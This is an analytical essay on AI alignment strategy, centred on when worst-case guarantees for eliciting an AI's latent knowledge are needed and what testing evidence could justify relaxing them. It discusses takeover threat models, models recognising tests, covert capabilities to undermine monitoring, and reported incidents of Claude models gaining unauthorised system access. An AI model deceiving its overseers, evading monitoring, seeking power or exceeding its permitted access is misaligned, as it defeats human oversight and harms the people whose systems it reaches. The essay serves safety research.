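On this argument, people who think disaster is unlikely should work on scenarios worse than they expect, and people who think it nearly certain should work on scenarios better than they expect. For example, someone who is sure that ontology mismatches will be catastrophic might do best to assume that networks mostly learn human concepts and try to make typical-case methods work.

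### When is average performance enough?

Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a setting *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. They care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. In such a setting, the AI may do badly for a while when circumstances change, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

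To make this precise, let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of the future if the AI gives output $y$ at step $t$ and behaves as an aligned system from then on. Let $y_t$ be its actual output and $y_t^*$ the output of an aligned system. The value after one actual output equals the value of continuing with an aligned output at the next step, so the total loss is a sum of separate losses:

$$U_0(y_0^*) - U_T(y_T) = \sum_{t=0}^{T}\left[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right]$$

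Training can reduce this total by reducing the average loss per decision. If the loss from any one decision is at most $\rho$, and retraining takes $k$ steps, Christiano aims for a total loss that grows no faster than $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

For example, let $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, and ignore the constant factor. Over a million decisions, the total loss is about 100,000, or 0.1 per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the loss per decision falls to about 0.01. But if a single decision could cause a loss of a billion, the limit on the total loss would be far larger than the value of everything else the AI did, so the guarantee would be useless.

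Gradient descent has a guarantee of this form for convex problems, where it can't get stuck in a false low point. Training a neural network isn't convex, but Christiano expected similar behaviour there, though only for informal reasons. He therefore thought the main difficulty in a low-stakes setting was finding a good objective, meaning a way to score decisions that captures what people want.

Part of the difficulty of correcting mistakes is eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because retraining can correct an error only if somebody gives the decision a bad score. Suppose an AI guards thousands of cheap, insured stones. If people eventually notice every theft, they can retrain the AI after each failure, so good average performance is enough. If the AI replaces the stones with perfect fakes, each loss is still small, but nobody notices it or retrains the AI, so the losses build up.

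Christiano similarly warned that, on a larger scale, even a world with enough safeguards to make every big change slow could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. One reader later thought researchers could declare victory on low-stakes alignment. This may be fair for errors people notice, but it doesn't cover hidden ones.

Many small decisions can also create a high-stakes setting, even if each one could be reversed on its own. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about risks from AI, Christiano compared widespread delegation to hiring 100 billion employees. By the time people noticed a problem, the new workforce could be much more powerful than they were and able to stop them from replacing it.

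### The first critical attempt

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the extreme high-stakes case, because people won't get a second try if the first one fails. Yudkowsky returns to the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026).

One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Viking 1 lander, which engineers built so that they could update its software from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could then receive no more updates, so nobody could undo the mistake. A reporter could fail in a similar way. People would rely on it to find out when the AI's concepts had drifted, but if it were a human simulator, it would tell them that all was well.

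NASA lost contact with another probe, the Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel and oxidizer vapours leaked slowly during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA understood the relevant physics and could test parts of the probe on Earth, but it couldn't reproduce the whole flight.

Yudkowsky argues that developers face a harder version of this problem because they can experiment safely only on AIs that are too weak to take over, and those AIs, if they reason well, know they are too weak. Testing them is therefore a poor way to find out whether a stronger AI can be trusted, just as lending someone ten dollars is a poor way to find out whether you can trust them with a billion.

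*Irretrievability* concludes that sensible engineers recognise which projects are beyond them, and would not try to build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. It explicitly denies that people should work everything out from pure theory. Soares, in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction*, calls for an international ban on research towards superintelligence. The argument is therefore mainly against building such systems. It supports the worst-case standard less directly, as a requirement if people build them anyway.

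Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) replies that having only one chance doesn't make failure likely. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since you couldn't learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. People drink it without worrying because they have good evidence that it doesn't. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things on the first attempt, such as the Moon landing, by practising in similar situations where mistakes do less harm. Researchers can also learn from AIs that try to take over and fail.

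Carlsmith thinks the main question is whether people can learn enough in this way. Several participants in the discussion of *Irretrievability* largely agreed. Yudkowsky's supporters complained that critics kept rebutting the claim that experiments teach nothing, which he hadn't made. Others replied that the disagreement was about how much of what people learn from weaker systems applies to stronger ones, and that the essay couldn't settle this.

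The historical examples have the same limitation. They show that careful preparation can fail, but Yudkowsky chose them because the preparation failed. One commenter pointed out that Germany also had only one chance to get past France's Maginot Line in 1940, and succeeded.

Critics also dispute how likely disaster is. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that Yudkowsky has not justified putting its probability above 98%. A much lower figure could be enough to settle the choice between standards, since even a 10% chance of an irreversible disaster would be an excellent reason to look for something better than a method that usually works.

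### How failures add up

Suppose people make $n$ irreversible decisions, each with an independent probability $p$ of disaster. The chance of surviving all of them is $(1-p)^n$.

| Chance of disaster per decision | 10 decisions | 100 decisions | 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A method that works 99% of the time is therefore good enough for a few such decisions, but over a thousand it will almost certainly fail at least once. The same arithmetic applies if a single project has many separate ways to fail. Shlegeris gives the example of a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. This is unlikely, but there may be a hundred other dangers that are about as plausible. If each had a 1% chance of causing disaster, the overall risk would be 63%, so some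 people should work on dangers that are each unlikely.

However, ontology mismatches may not be independent. Copies of a trained model share the same parameters, so they are likely to share any fault in their concepts. Suppose there are 100 AIs, each with a 1% chance of a dangerous fault.

| | Separate faults | One fault shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster if any AI fails | 63% | 1% |
| Disaster only if at least half fail | Almost 0% | 1% |

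Faults shared across systems are safer than independent ones if a single failure is fatal, because each independent fault adds another chance of failure. Shared faults are much more dangerous, however, if people can cope with isolated failures but not with many at once.

Carlsmith distinguishes situations in which a single AI could take over by itself from those in which many AIs would have to coordinate, or seek power independently within a short or a long period. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. It would be harder to stop AIs from collectively becoming powerful enough to do so, particularly if people relied on some of them to restrain the others. Using several copies of one model for this would add little protection against a mistaken concept that they all share.

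### Expected value and maximin

Decision theory offers two simple rules for choosing between the standards. *Expected value* weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest average. *Maximin* ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

Suppose developers can either deploy a system now with a typical-case method or wait for a better method. The numbers measure the value of each outcome.

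| | If the typical-case method works | If it fails | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Deploying has the higher expected value if the chance of failure is below 20%, but waiting is better under maximin even if that chance is one in a billion. Now suppose there is a small chance that, while the developers wait, a rival causes the same disaster by deploying an unsafe system. The worst outcome of waiting is then also 0, so the two options rank equally under maximin. Maximin is therefore least useful in a race, even though people may most want guidance then.

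*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) notes that some views fall between these extremes, giving the worst case extra weight without considering it exclusively. In the example, suppose the chance of failure is 5% and waiting is safe. A rule that took a weighted average of the expected value and the worst outcome would favour waiting if the worst outcome had more than about 16% of the weight.

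The paper traces worst-case reasoning to two attitudes. *Ambiguity aversion* means assuming unfavourable probabilities when we can't assign precise ones. *Risk avoidance* means giving more weight to bad outcomes even when we know how likely they are. Better evidence about trained models could address ambiguity aversion but would have little effect on risk avoidance, because two people could agree that 1% of training runs produce a dangerous world model and still disagree about whether to accept that risk.

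### When do philosophers defend maximin?

Maximin is well known from the work of John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing their place in society. Rawls defended the rule only under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position*, he later said that it alone can't justify his principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off.

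Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, defends a narrow version of the *precautionary principle*, which recommends acting against a serious threat before science has fully established it. Critics call the principle vacuous or extreme. Gardiner uses Rawls's conditions to limit it to cases where people don't know the probabilities or have good reason to doubt them, care little about the possible gains, and face unacceptable outcomes. He argues that climate change plausibly qualifies because some possible outcomes are catastrophic, the probability of abrupt change is unknown, and stabilising emissions would cost about 2% of world production.

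A threat must also be realistic, or people would have to guard against every imaginable disaster. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, says that a threat must meet this requirement before people can accept weaker evidence because the harm would be greater. Hopster also endorses proportionality, which requires that precautions not do more harm than the threat.

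*There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule captures precaution, and that a collection of practices from navigation captures it better. Even so, Gardiner's conditions are a useful check on whether ontology mismatch calls for anything as strict as maximin.

### Does ontology mismatch meet the conditions?

**Unknown probabilities.** Researchers have some of the relevant frequencies for systems like today's, such as how often a probe recovers an answer that a model was trained to misreport. They have no comparable figures for future systems on questions whose answers people can't check. Hopster illustrates a similar gap with a climate model that gives an ice sheet an 18% chance of starting to collapse. The model could be wrong, so people also need to know how far to trust the 18%. A probe's high recovery rate on answers that models were trained to misreport has the same problem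 when developers apply it to more advanced systems. This condition holds for the cases that worry ARC, but not for every use of AI.

The hardest condition to meet is having little interest in the gains. Advanced AI might cure diseases and make people much richer, and many developers care a great deal about arriving first. ARC assumes as much when it requires a solution to be competitive. If a safer method would arrive in two years, deploying now would gain only two years of benefits, which is small next to a permanent disaster. But if no such method ever arrives, waiting means giving up the benefits altogether. Whether the condition holds therefore depends on whether a worst-case solution exists, which nobody knows.

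Losing control of the future to AI is clearly an unacceptable outcome, but most ontology mismatches would have much smaller effects. For example, De Blanc's corridor robot might stop one square short of the wall. A mismatch becomes unacceptable when the AI has enough power to do irreversible harm and people rely on the mismatched concept to prevent that harm.

The human simulator easily passes the test of being a realistic threat, since experiments have already found probes that track what somebody would say instead of what is true. A predictor that simulates an entire civilisation to predict a camera's output doesn't pass, at least for systems anyone could build. ARC's rule that a failure story must be plausible serves a similar purpose, although its threshold is low.

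**Proportionate precautions.** Extra tests, or limits on what an AI may do without approval, are a small burden compared with a disaster. An indefinite halt is a much larger burden, and if only one developer halts, a less careful one could take the lead. Waiting offers little protection if somebody else is likely to take the same risk with worse safeguards.

So the conditions don't support maximin for AI as a whole. They come closest to holding for decisions in which people would irreversibly hand over power to a system and couldn't check the concepts they were relying on. A strict standard seems reasonable for those decisions, even if developers use typical-case methods everywhere else. Ordinary tests could be enough evidence to let the SmartVault's AI propose ways to clean the floor, but people would need much better evidence before letting it control every camera and the only door.

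### How should researchers divide their effort?

The choice of a standard for deployment doesn't determine what to work on beforehand, because researchers can pursue worst-case and typical-case methods at the same time. The best way to divide effort between them depends on how likely typical-case methods are to stop working.

One guide is Christiano's estimate of a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down, meaning that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work from an AI without it taking over. He gave this definition after a reader of *Returning to ARC* objected that the methods already fail, since current systems don't reliably do what people intend. Current systems do pass his less demanding test. The estimate is a personal judgement that covers every cause of breakdown, so the part due to ontology mismatch must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

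The following example uses the middle of Christiano's range, but the other numbers are invented. Let $b = 0.25$ be the chance that typical-case methods can't work, and let $x$ be the share of effort spent on them. In worlds where they can work, each fifth of the total effort spent on them halves the chance of a fatal mistake in applying them:

$$s = 1 - 2^{-5x}$$

The remaining effort goes into a worst-case method. There is a chance $c$ that such a method exists and that enough work would find it in time. Each fifth of the effort halves the chance of missing it, so the probability of having it is

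$$w = c\left(1 - 2^{-5(1-x)}\right)$$

A worst-case method would work in either kind of world, so the overall chance of success is

$$(1-b)\left[1-(1-s)(1-w)\right] + b\,w$$

| Effort on typical-case methods | $c$ = 5% | $c$ = 20% | $c$ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 71.1% | 73.3% | 77.7% |
| 60% | 66.9% | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| 40% | 58.2% | 63.9% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 4.8% | 19.4% | 48.4% |

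Putting all the effort into the worst-case method is a bad idea in every column. If the method has a 5% chance of existing and being found, giving it even a fifth of the effort does slightly more harm than good. If the chance is 50%, the best share is about two-fifths. In the middle column, moving a fifth of the effort makes no difference when $b$ is 20% and adds 1.25 percentage points when $b$ is 30%. The best division of effort therefore depends more on whether anyone can find a worst-case method than on where in Christiano's range the truth lies.

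The example also treats typical-case research as a single method. In practice there are many methods, but having several helps only if they fail in different circumstances. Three safeguards that each fail a quarter of the time would all fail together about 1.6% of the time if they were independent, but 25% of the time if the same weakness caused every failure. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) tentatively concluded that many alignment techniques share ways of failing, although they also vary a good deal. It argued that researchers should prioritize techniques without the usual weaknesses.

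Christiano sees the same problem in current research. Attempts to influence how models generalise could all fail if capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of the details of training. Monitoring methods could all fail once people can't recognise harmful behaviour even when somebody points it out. Christiano defends ARC's approach by arguing that it would probably work even if the attempts to shape generalisation failed. A backup can be useful in this way without meeting the worst-case standard, as long as it doesn't depend on the same favourable facts as the methods it backs up.

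In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still thinks that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and a little into the most promising new approaches. He gives science a bigger role than he did in 2016. His view roughly matches the middle column of the table, though it doesn't rest on a similar calculation.

### What if nobody can meet the stricter standard?

If developers are going to deploy a system anyway, a reporter that works 95% of the time protects people better than an unfinished theory that would have worked every time. Searching for the theory may also have taken talented people away from improving the reporter.

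In *My research methodology*, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no major theoretical insight was coming and only experimental work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and experimental work to proceed in parallel. Experiments might also reveal unexpected dangers, or facts that make alignment easier, and teams need practice at making methods work in real systems.

Christiano also argued that a failed search could be useful. If every algorithm fails, researchers can look for what the failures have in common, and may find a simple "hard case" in which misalignment seems unavoidable. They can then ask what would have to be true of real systems to rule that case out. He counted this as a second way to succeed, because it would identify the assumptions that any working method needs.

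ARC's search for an honest reporter has already produced results of this kind. For example, anyone who wants to rely on a complexity penalty should first measure how quickly a direct translator grows with the predictor. For a penalty on computation time, they should first check whether looking up an answer in the predictor takes less computation than simulating a person. An engineer who had only seen these penalties work on small models might not have known to check either.

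This defence works only if somebody acts on the findings. According to a reader of *Irretrievability*, at least two people had calculated in classified reports how a Chernobyl-type reactor could explode under the conditions in which one later did. Officials thought the technical fix was too expensive for such a small risk, so the manuals told operators to keep the reactor out of the dangerous state. But the control system didn't display the quantity that would have shown how close the reactor was to that state, and operators had to get it from a computer in another building.

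## What evidence would justify relaxing the worst-case demand?

Before people trust a typical-case method with an irreversible decision, they need to know how often it fails. The obvious evidence is a long series of tests without a failure, which supports a precise but limited claim.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a method fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set this chance to 5%:

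$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true failure rate were above $3/n$, we would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

To show that a method fails less than once in a million trials, we need 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4.7 million.

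Evidence from trials is good enough for some purposes. For example, 300,000 clean trials would support an estimate of a one in 100,000 chance of disaster per decision. At that rate, a thousand irreversible decisions carry a total risk of about 1%.

A clean record is less reassuring as a forecast. Suppose that before testing we considered every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. After $n$ clean trials, the chance that the next $m$ will also be clean is

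$$\frac{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n+m}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n}\,dp} = \frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

When $m = n$, this probability is about one half, so 3 million clean tests give us only even odds of getting through 3 million uses without a failure. For a 99% chance, we would need about 100 times as many tests as uses.

### When the tests differ from real use

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use, that they are independent, and that somebody notices every failure.

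Suppose a share $s$ of real cases are of a kind that never came up in testing. The method could fail on all of them, so the bound rises to

$$s + (1-s)\,\frac{3}{n}$$

If a share $s$ of the cases that arise in use never appear in testing, more tests of the same kind can't bring the upper bound on the failure rate below $s$. For example, years of trouble-free operation are no evidence about a critical program's maintenance mode if nobody ever switched it on. In a milder distribution shift, every case can appear in testing, but some are up to $R$ times as common in use. After $n$ tests without a failure, this raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate from about $3/n$ to $3R/n$.

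If testers notice only a share $d$ of the failures, the bound becomes $3/(dn)$. Testers notice none of a human simulator's errors about hidden thefts, so $d$ is zero and no number of tests gives a bound.

Correlated failures reduce the effective number of trials. If a program generates 3 million test questions from 300 templates, and the reporter gets either all or none of the questions from each template right, the test amounts to 300 trials.

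| Situation | Bound from 3 million clean tests |
|---|---|
| The tests match real use | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Some cases are 100 times as common in use | 1 in 10,000 |
| Testers notice 1 failure in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 real case in 1,000 is of an untested kind | about 1 in 1,000 |
| All questions come from 300 templates | 1 in 100 |
| Nobody can recognise the failures | none |

Correlation also makes the typical-case standard hard to verify. The standard concerns how often training produces a network that a method works on, so each network counts as one trial no matter how many questions we ask it. To show that the method fails on at most 1% of networks, we would need about 300 training runs without a failure, and no developer trains its largest model 300 times. Developers can still test the network they plan to release, but the result may not apply to its successor.

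The measured rate of serious incidents depends heavily on which cases are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, so Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a rate of one in 120 million.

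The lower figure doesn't show that Claude is safer, because it mostly reflects the addition of transcripts in which the model had little opportunity to do the same thing. The four incidents weren't independent, since they all happened in tests built by one company, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Claude also reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a simpler filter had flagged, so it could have missed problems that Claude models tend not to recognise.

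### The argument from software reliability

Engineers of safety-critical software reached the limits of testing decades ago. At its strictest level, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 requires software that runs continuously to have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that software meets this requirement takes 300 million hours of running without a failure. That is about 34,000 years, or 34 years with 1,000 copies running at once.

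Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical testing can't establish the very low failure rates that life-critical software requires. They also rejected two shortcuts. The first, extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, still takes too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and multiply the versions' failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, which no feasible experiment could confirm at such low rates.

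Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered models of a system's structure and less formal arguments from good engineering practice. They found that combining several kinds of evidence lets engineers justify stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims of extremely low failure rates. A complex program may be that reliable, but nobody can show it. Safety standards do not fully reflect this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at the strictest level, while another part states that demonstrating such reliability this way is very difficult.

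AI developers can test a language model on millions of questions quickly, whereas these engineers have to run a flight computer for an hour to get an hour of evidence. So for AI, running enough tests is often a smaller problem than making them resemble real use.

Doubts about an argument's assumptions limit it in much the same way. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, studied what an expert who is not completely sure of a claim can safely conclude. Suppose the expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a million uses. In the worst case, the system is certain to fail if the expert is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next use could be as high as

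$$0.99 \times 10^{-6} + 0.01 \approx 1\%$$

The doubt about the argument's premises adds about 10,000 times as much risk as the claimed failure rate. An argument that an AI has human concepts therefore can't support a risk estimate of one in a million unless people are almost completely sure of its premises.

### Can small samples predict rare behaviour?

Counting failures discards useful information, because when two questions both get safe answers, one may have come much closer to getting a bad answer than the other. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict failures they hadn't yet seen.

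For each query $x$, they estimated the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model responds with a particular bad behaviour. Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. A standard result about extreme values suggests that, for large $n$,

$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-\alpha}$$

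where $C$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted this curve to the ten highest probabilities in a small test set and extended it.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the curve predicts that it will shrink by a third again each time queries become ten times rarer.

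| Queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest query's expected probability | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 6.5% |
| Source | measured | measured | forecast | forecast | forecast |

A thousand tests would almost certainly show no bad answers in this example, but we could still forecast trouble at larger scales.

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances. With 900 queries, they predicted the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000 to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all their settings, the forecasts were that close 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler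 method.

The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions that tested whether a model would seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. However, a model's choices on such questions may not match what it does when it acts freely.

This improves on the rule of three, but only under favourable conditions. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and drew the small and large sets of queries from the same source, so they did not test the method under distribution shift. The method also requires the risk to rise smoothly towards the extreme. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a secret number, its ten riskiest test queries will look like any others, and extrapolating from them will not reveal the danger.

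ELK poses a further obstacle, because researchers can calculate an elicitation probability only for bad behaviour they can recognise. They could use the method to predict how often a reporter will make errors that people can detect, but not how often it will wrongly report a diamond as safe after a perfect theft.

### Safety cases

Tests can't settle the matter alone, so developers need an argument that connects their evidence to their claim. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It requires direct evidence that the finished system meets its goals, whereas traditional certification often requires developers to follow approved practices. The US National Academies recommended this approach for software, with developers explicitly stating the system's most important properties and their assumptions about its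 surroundings. They warned that even an organisation with the best process can produce seriously flawed software.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which is close to a safety case for deployed AI models, concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR agreed that the risk was low, but its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) warned that "instinctual" misaligned reasoning could go unnoticed. A distorted concept could produce such reasoning, because a model could act on the concept without working out a plan.

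Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a longer argument with eight main claims. The most important is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to deliberately undermine human monitoring. Several other claims depend on this one. If models can't hide their misbehaviour, Anthropic's failure to find severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there is little of it.

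None of the eight claims is about whether the models' concepts match human ones, and no published safety case appears to make such a claim. A match doesn't follow from the claim about covert capabilities, because a human simulator misleads people without intending to. *Risk Report* does acknowledge that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale, and that models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

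### METR's review of the August report

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than they would have judged from the public evidence.

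The review was fairly lightweight. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither.

An AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe whatever concepts it uses, so an argument from limited capability covers every world model, as the worst-case standard requires. But this argument stops working as capabilities improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July. This time METR had much more access to Anthropic's data, and it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

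When limited capability is no longer a good argument for relaxing the worst-case demand, the case for doing so will depend largely on how sensitive the tests are. Suppose that, before an audit, we put the chance that a model is severely misaligned at 5%. The audit is thorough, never flags a well-behaved model, and finds nothing.

| Chance that the audit would detect the misalignment | 10% | 50% | 95% |
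|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of misalignment after a clean audit | 4.5% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

An audit that would probably miss the problem should barely change our estimate of the risk, however many transcripts it covers. METR (2026) questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model could often tell that it was being tested. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the model was very low, but it would have been less confident without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Public use shows how a model behaves outside tests, though it reveals only the failures that somebody notices.

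Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside auditors still have little to verify. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to do well on the companies' alignment tests.

A safety case that covered ontology would give auditors specific claims to check. For the SmartVault, it would need at least three: that the predictor has variables that determine whether the diamond is there, that the reporter bases its answers on those variables, and that it still does so when the AI searches for unfamiliar plans. Four kinds of evidence could support these claims.

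### A theorem whose conditions people can check

The best result would be a theorem that guarantees an accurate translation for every network with some property, together with a practical way to check a trained network for that property. If $C$ is the set of networks that pass the check, the theorem would establish that

$$\text{for every } m \in C,\ \text{the method works on } m.$$

Training might still produce networks outside $C$, but developers could discard them. This would keep the guarantee without requiring it to cover everything in $M$. Unlike selection by ordinary tests, this would do no harm, because every network that passed the check would have the property. The amount of training needed would depend on how many networks pass. If only one in ten did, developers would have to do about ten times as much training, which ARC would not consider competitive.

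The theorem on natural latents isn't yet a result of this kind. It guarantees accuracy only on average, and its conditions concern the probabilities of observations, which people usually have to estimate from samples. Suppose a stronger theorem held only if a thief fooled both the camera and the scale at most once in a billion times. Even 3 million observations without a failure would support a limit of only one in a million, and people might not recognise the thefts that fooled both instruments.

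Conditions on a network's wiring are easier to verify. For instance, an engineer can confirm that the reporter receives no input from the layers that compute the footage. But this may not be enough, because earlier layers might already contain what people will believe about the diamond, as in ARC's example of the careful thief.

### Translation measured as capability grows

Without a theorem, researchers could measure how hard it is to translate human concepts out of increasingly capable models. They would choose the concepts in advance, include convincing fakes in the tests, and report the result for the worst concept as well as the average. They should also run the same probes on untrained networks, since a flexible enough probe can learn a concept instead of finding it in the network.

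The size of the simplest accurate translator would be especially informative. Suppose a human simulator needs a million parameters whatever the size of the predictor, while a direct translator needs 1,000 today. If the direct translator doubles in size each time the predictor becomes ten times larger, it will still be the simpler of the two until the predictor has grown by a factor of about 10 billion. If it grows tenfold each time, the advantage disappears after a factor of only 1,000. A complexity penalty would then be reasonable in one case and dangerous in the other. (These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.)

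I would find the results persuasive if translation stayed accurate, or improved, as training compute rose by several factors of ten, and if researchers had correctly forecast the results for the latest models before testing them. Translation would also have to stay accurate after large amounts of RL. Such evidence could justify using a typical-case method on the next model in the series, as long as developers trained it in much the same way. It would be weak support for using the method on a model that is many times larger or that reasons without words.

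The measurements could mislead because people can only test concepts they have labels for. "The diamond is in the room" might remain easy to translate in every case that people understand, even if the network treats some unfamiliar forms of tampering differently. The trend might also break when a more efficient way to represent the world becomes available.

### Questions that people can answer only later

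Elicitation experiments would be more relevant to ELK if they used facts that people could confirm only later. Mathematics is promising because a proof checker can eventually confirm which answer was right. Researchers could also ask about chemical reactions that nobody has tried, or about security flaws in a program that experts have declared safe.

Researchers would train a reporter on questions that people could answer at the time, record its answers to harder ones, and check those answers later. The questions that matter are those that people would have answered wrongly. If experts are right about 95% of the harder questions, a perfect human simulator also scores 95%, which looks impressive, but it gets every yes-or-no question in the remaining 5% wrong. A good direct translator gets nearly all of those right.

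By the rule of three, researchers need the reporter to answer about 300 questions that experts get wrong, all correctly, to be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 1% of such questions. If experts get one question in 20 wrong, researchers would have to find and check about 6,000 questions to get those 300.

Repeated success would be strong evidence that reporters can go beyond what people believe, and would justify relying on them for similar questions, particularly when the stakes are low. If a reporter worked in several very different domains, that would justify more trust in it in a new domain.

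But a reporter could pass by predicting what people will *eventually* conclude. That prediction matches the truth for a mathematical statement with a checked proof, but if nobody ever discovers a theft, people will conclude that the diamond was safe. Such a reporter would be another of Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulators, with future investigators as the evaluators. Researchers could reduce the danger by never training on the later answers, but the test can't rule it out completely. The model might also detect that these are questions people intend to check.

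### Explanations that predict behaviour under shift

An explanation of a network would be most useful if it let people predict failures in untested conditions. Under ARC's matching sampling principle, an estimator should do as well as sampling on familiar inputs. To justify relaxing the worst-case demand, an explanation would have to do better than sampling on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers could test this with a blind trial. One team would change a network so that it fails in certain rare circumstances, or train several networks and look for natural failures. Another team would construct explanations of the networks without seeing those circumstances, then predict how often each network would fail on sets of inputs that the first team chose. A good result would include correct predictions of failures that begin suddenly, since extrapolating a smooth curve would miss them.

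Consistently accurate predictions would justify more than any number of ordinary tests, because they would provide evidence about cases outside the tested range. In the formula for untested kinds of input, an explanation could replace the pessimistic assumption that the method fails on all of the share $s$. People might then be able to use a reporter in high-stakes decisions similar to those in the trials.

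An explanation that accounts for 99.9% of a network's performance could still leave out a mechanism that matters only during a theft. Planted failures may also be easier to explain than natural ones, since somebody designed them in human terms. The trial would be more convincing if it included networks with natural failures, and if the explanations came from an automatic method that also worked on larger networks. Christiano says that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, so this evidence is probably the furthest away.

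### Results that should make people stricter

The same experiments could instead support keeping the worst-case demand. They might show that direct translators grow as fast as the predictors, or that RL makes a concept unreadable even to a newly trained probe. The second result would be a good reason to distrust comparisons based on pretrained models.

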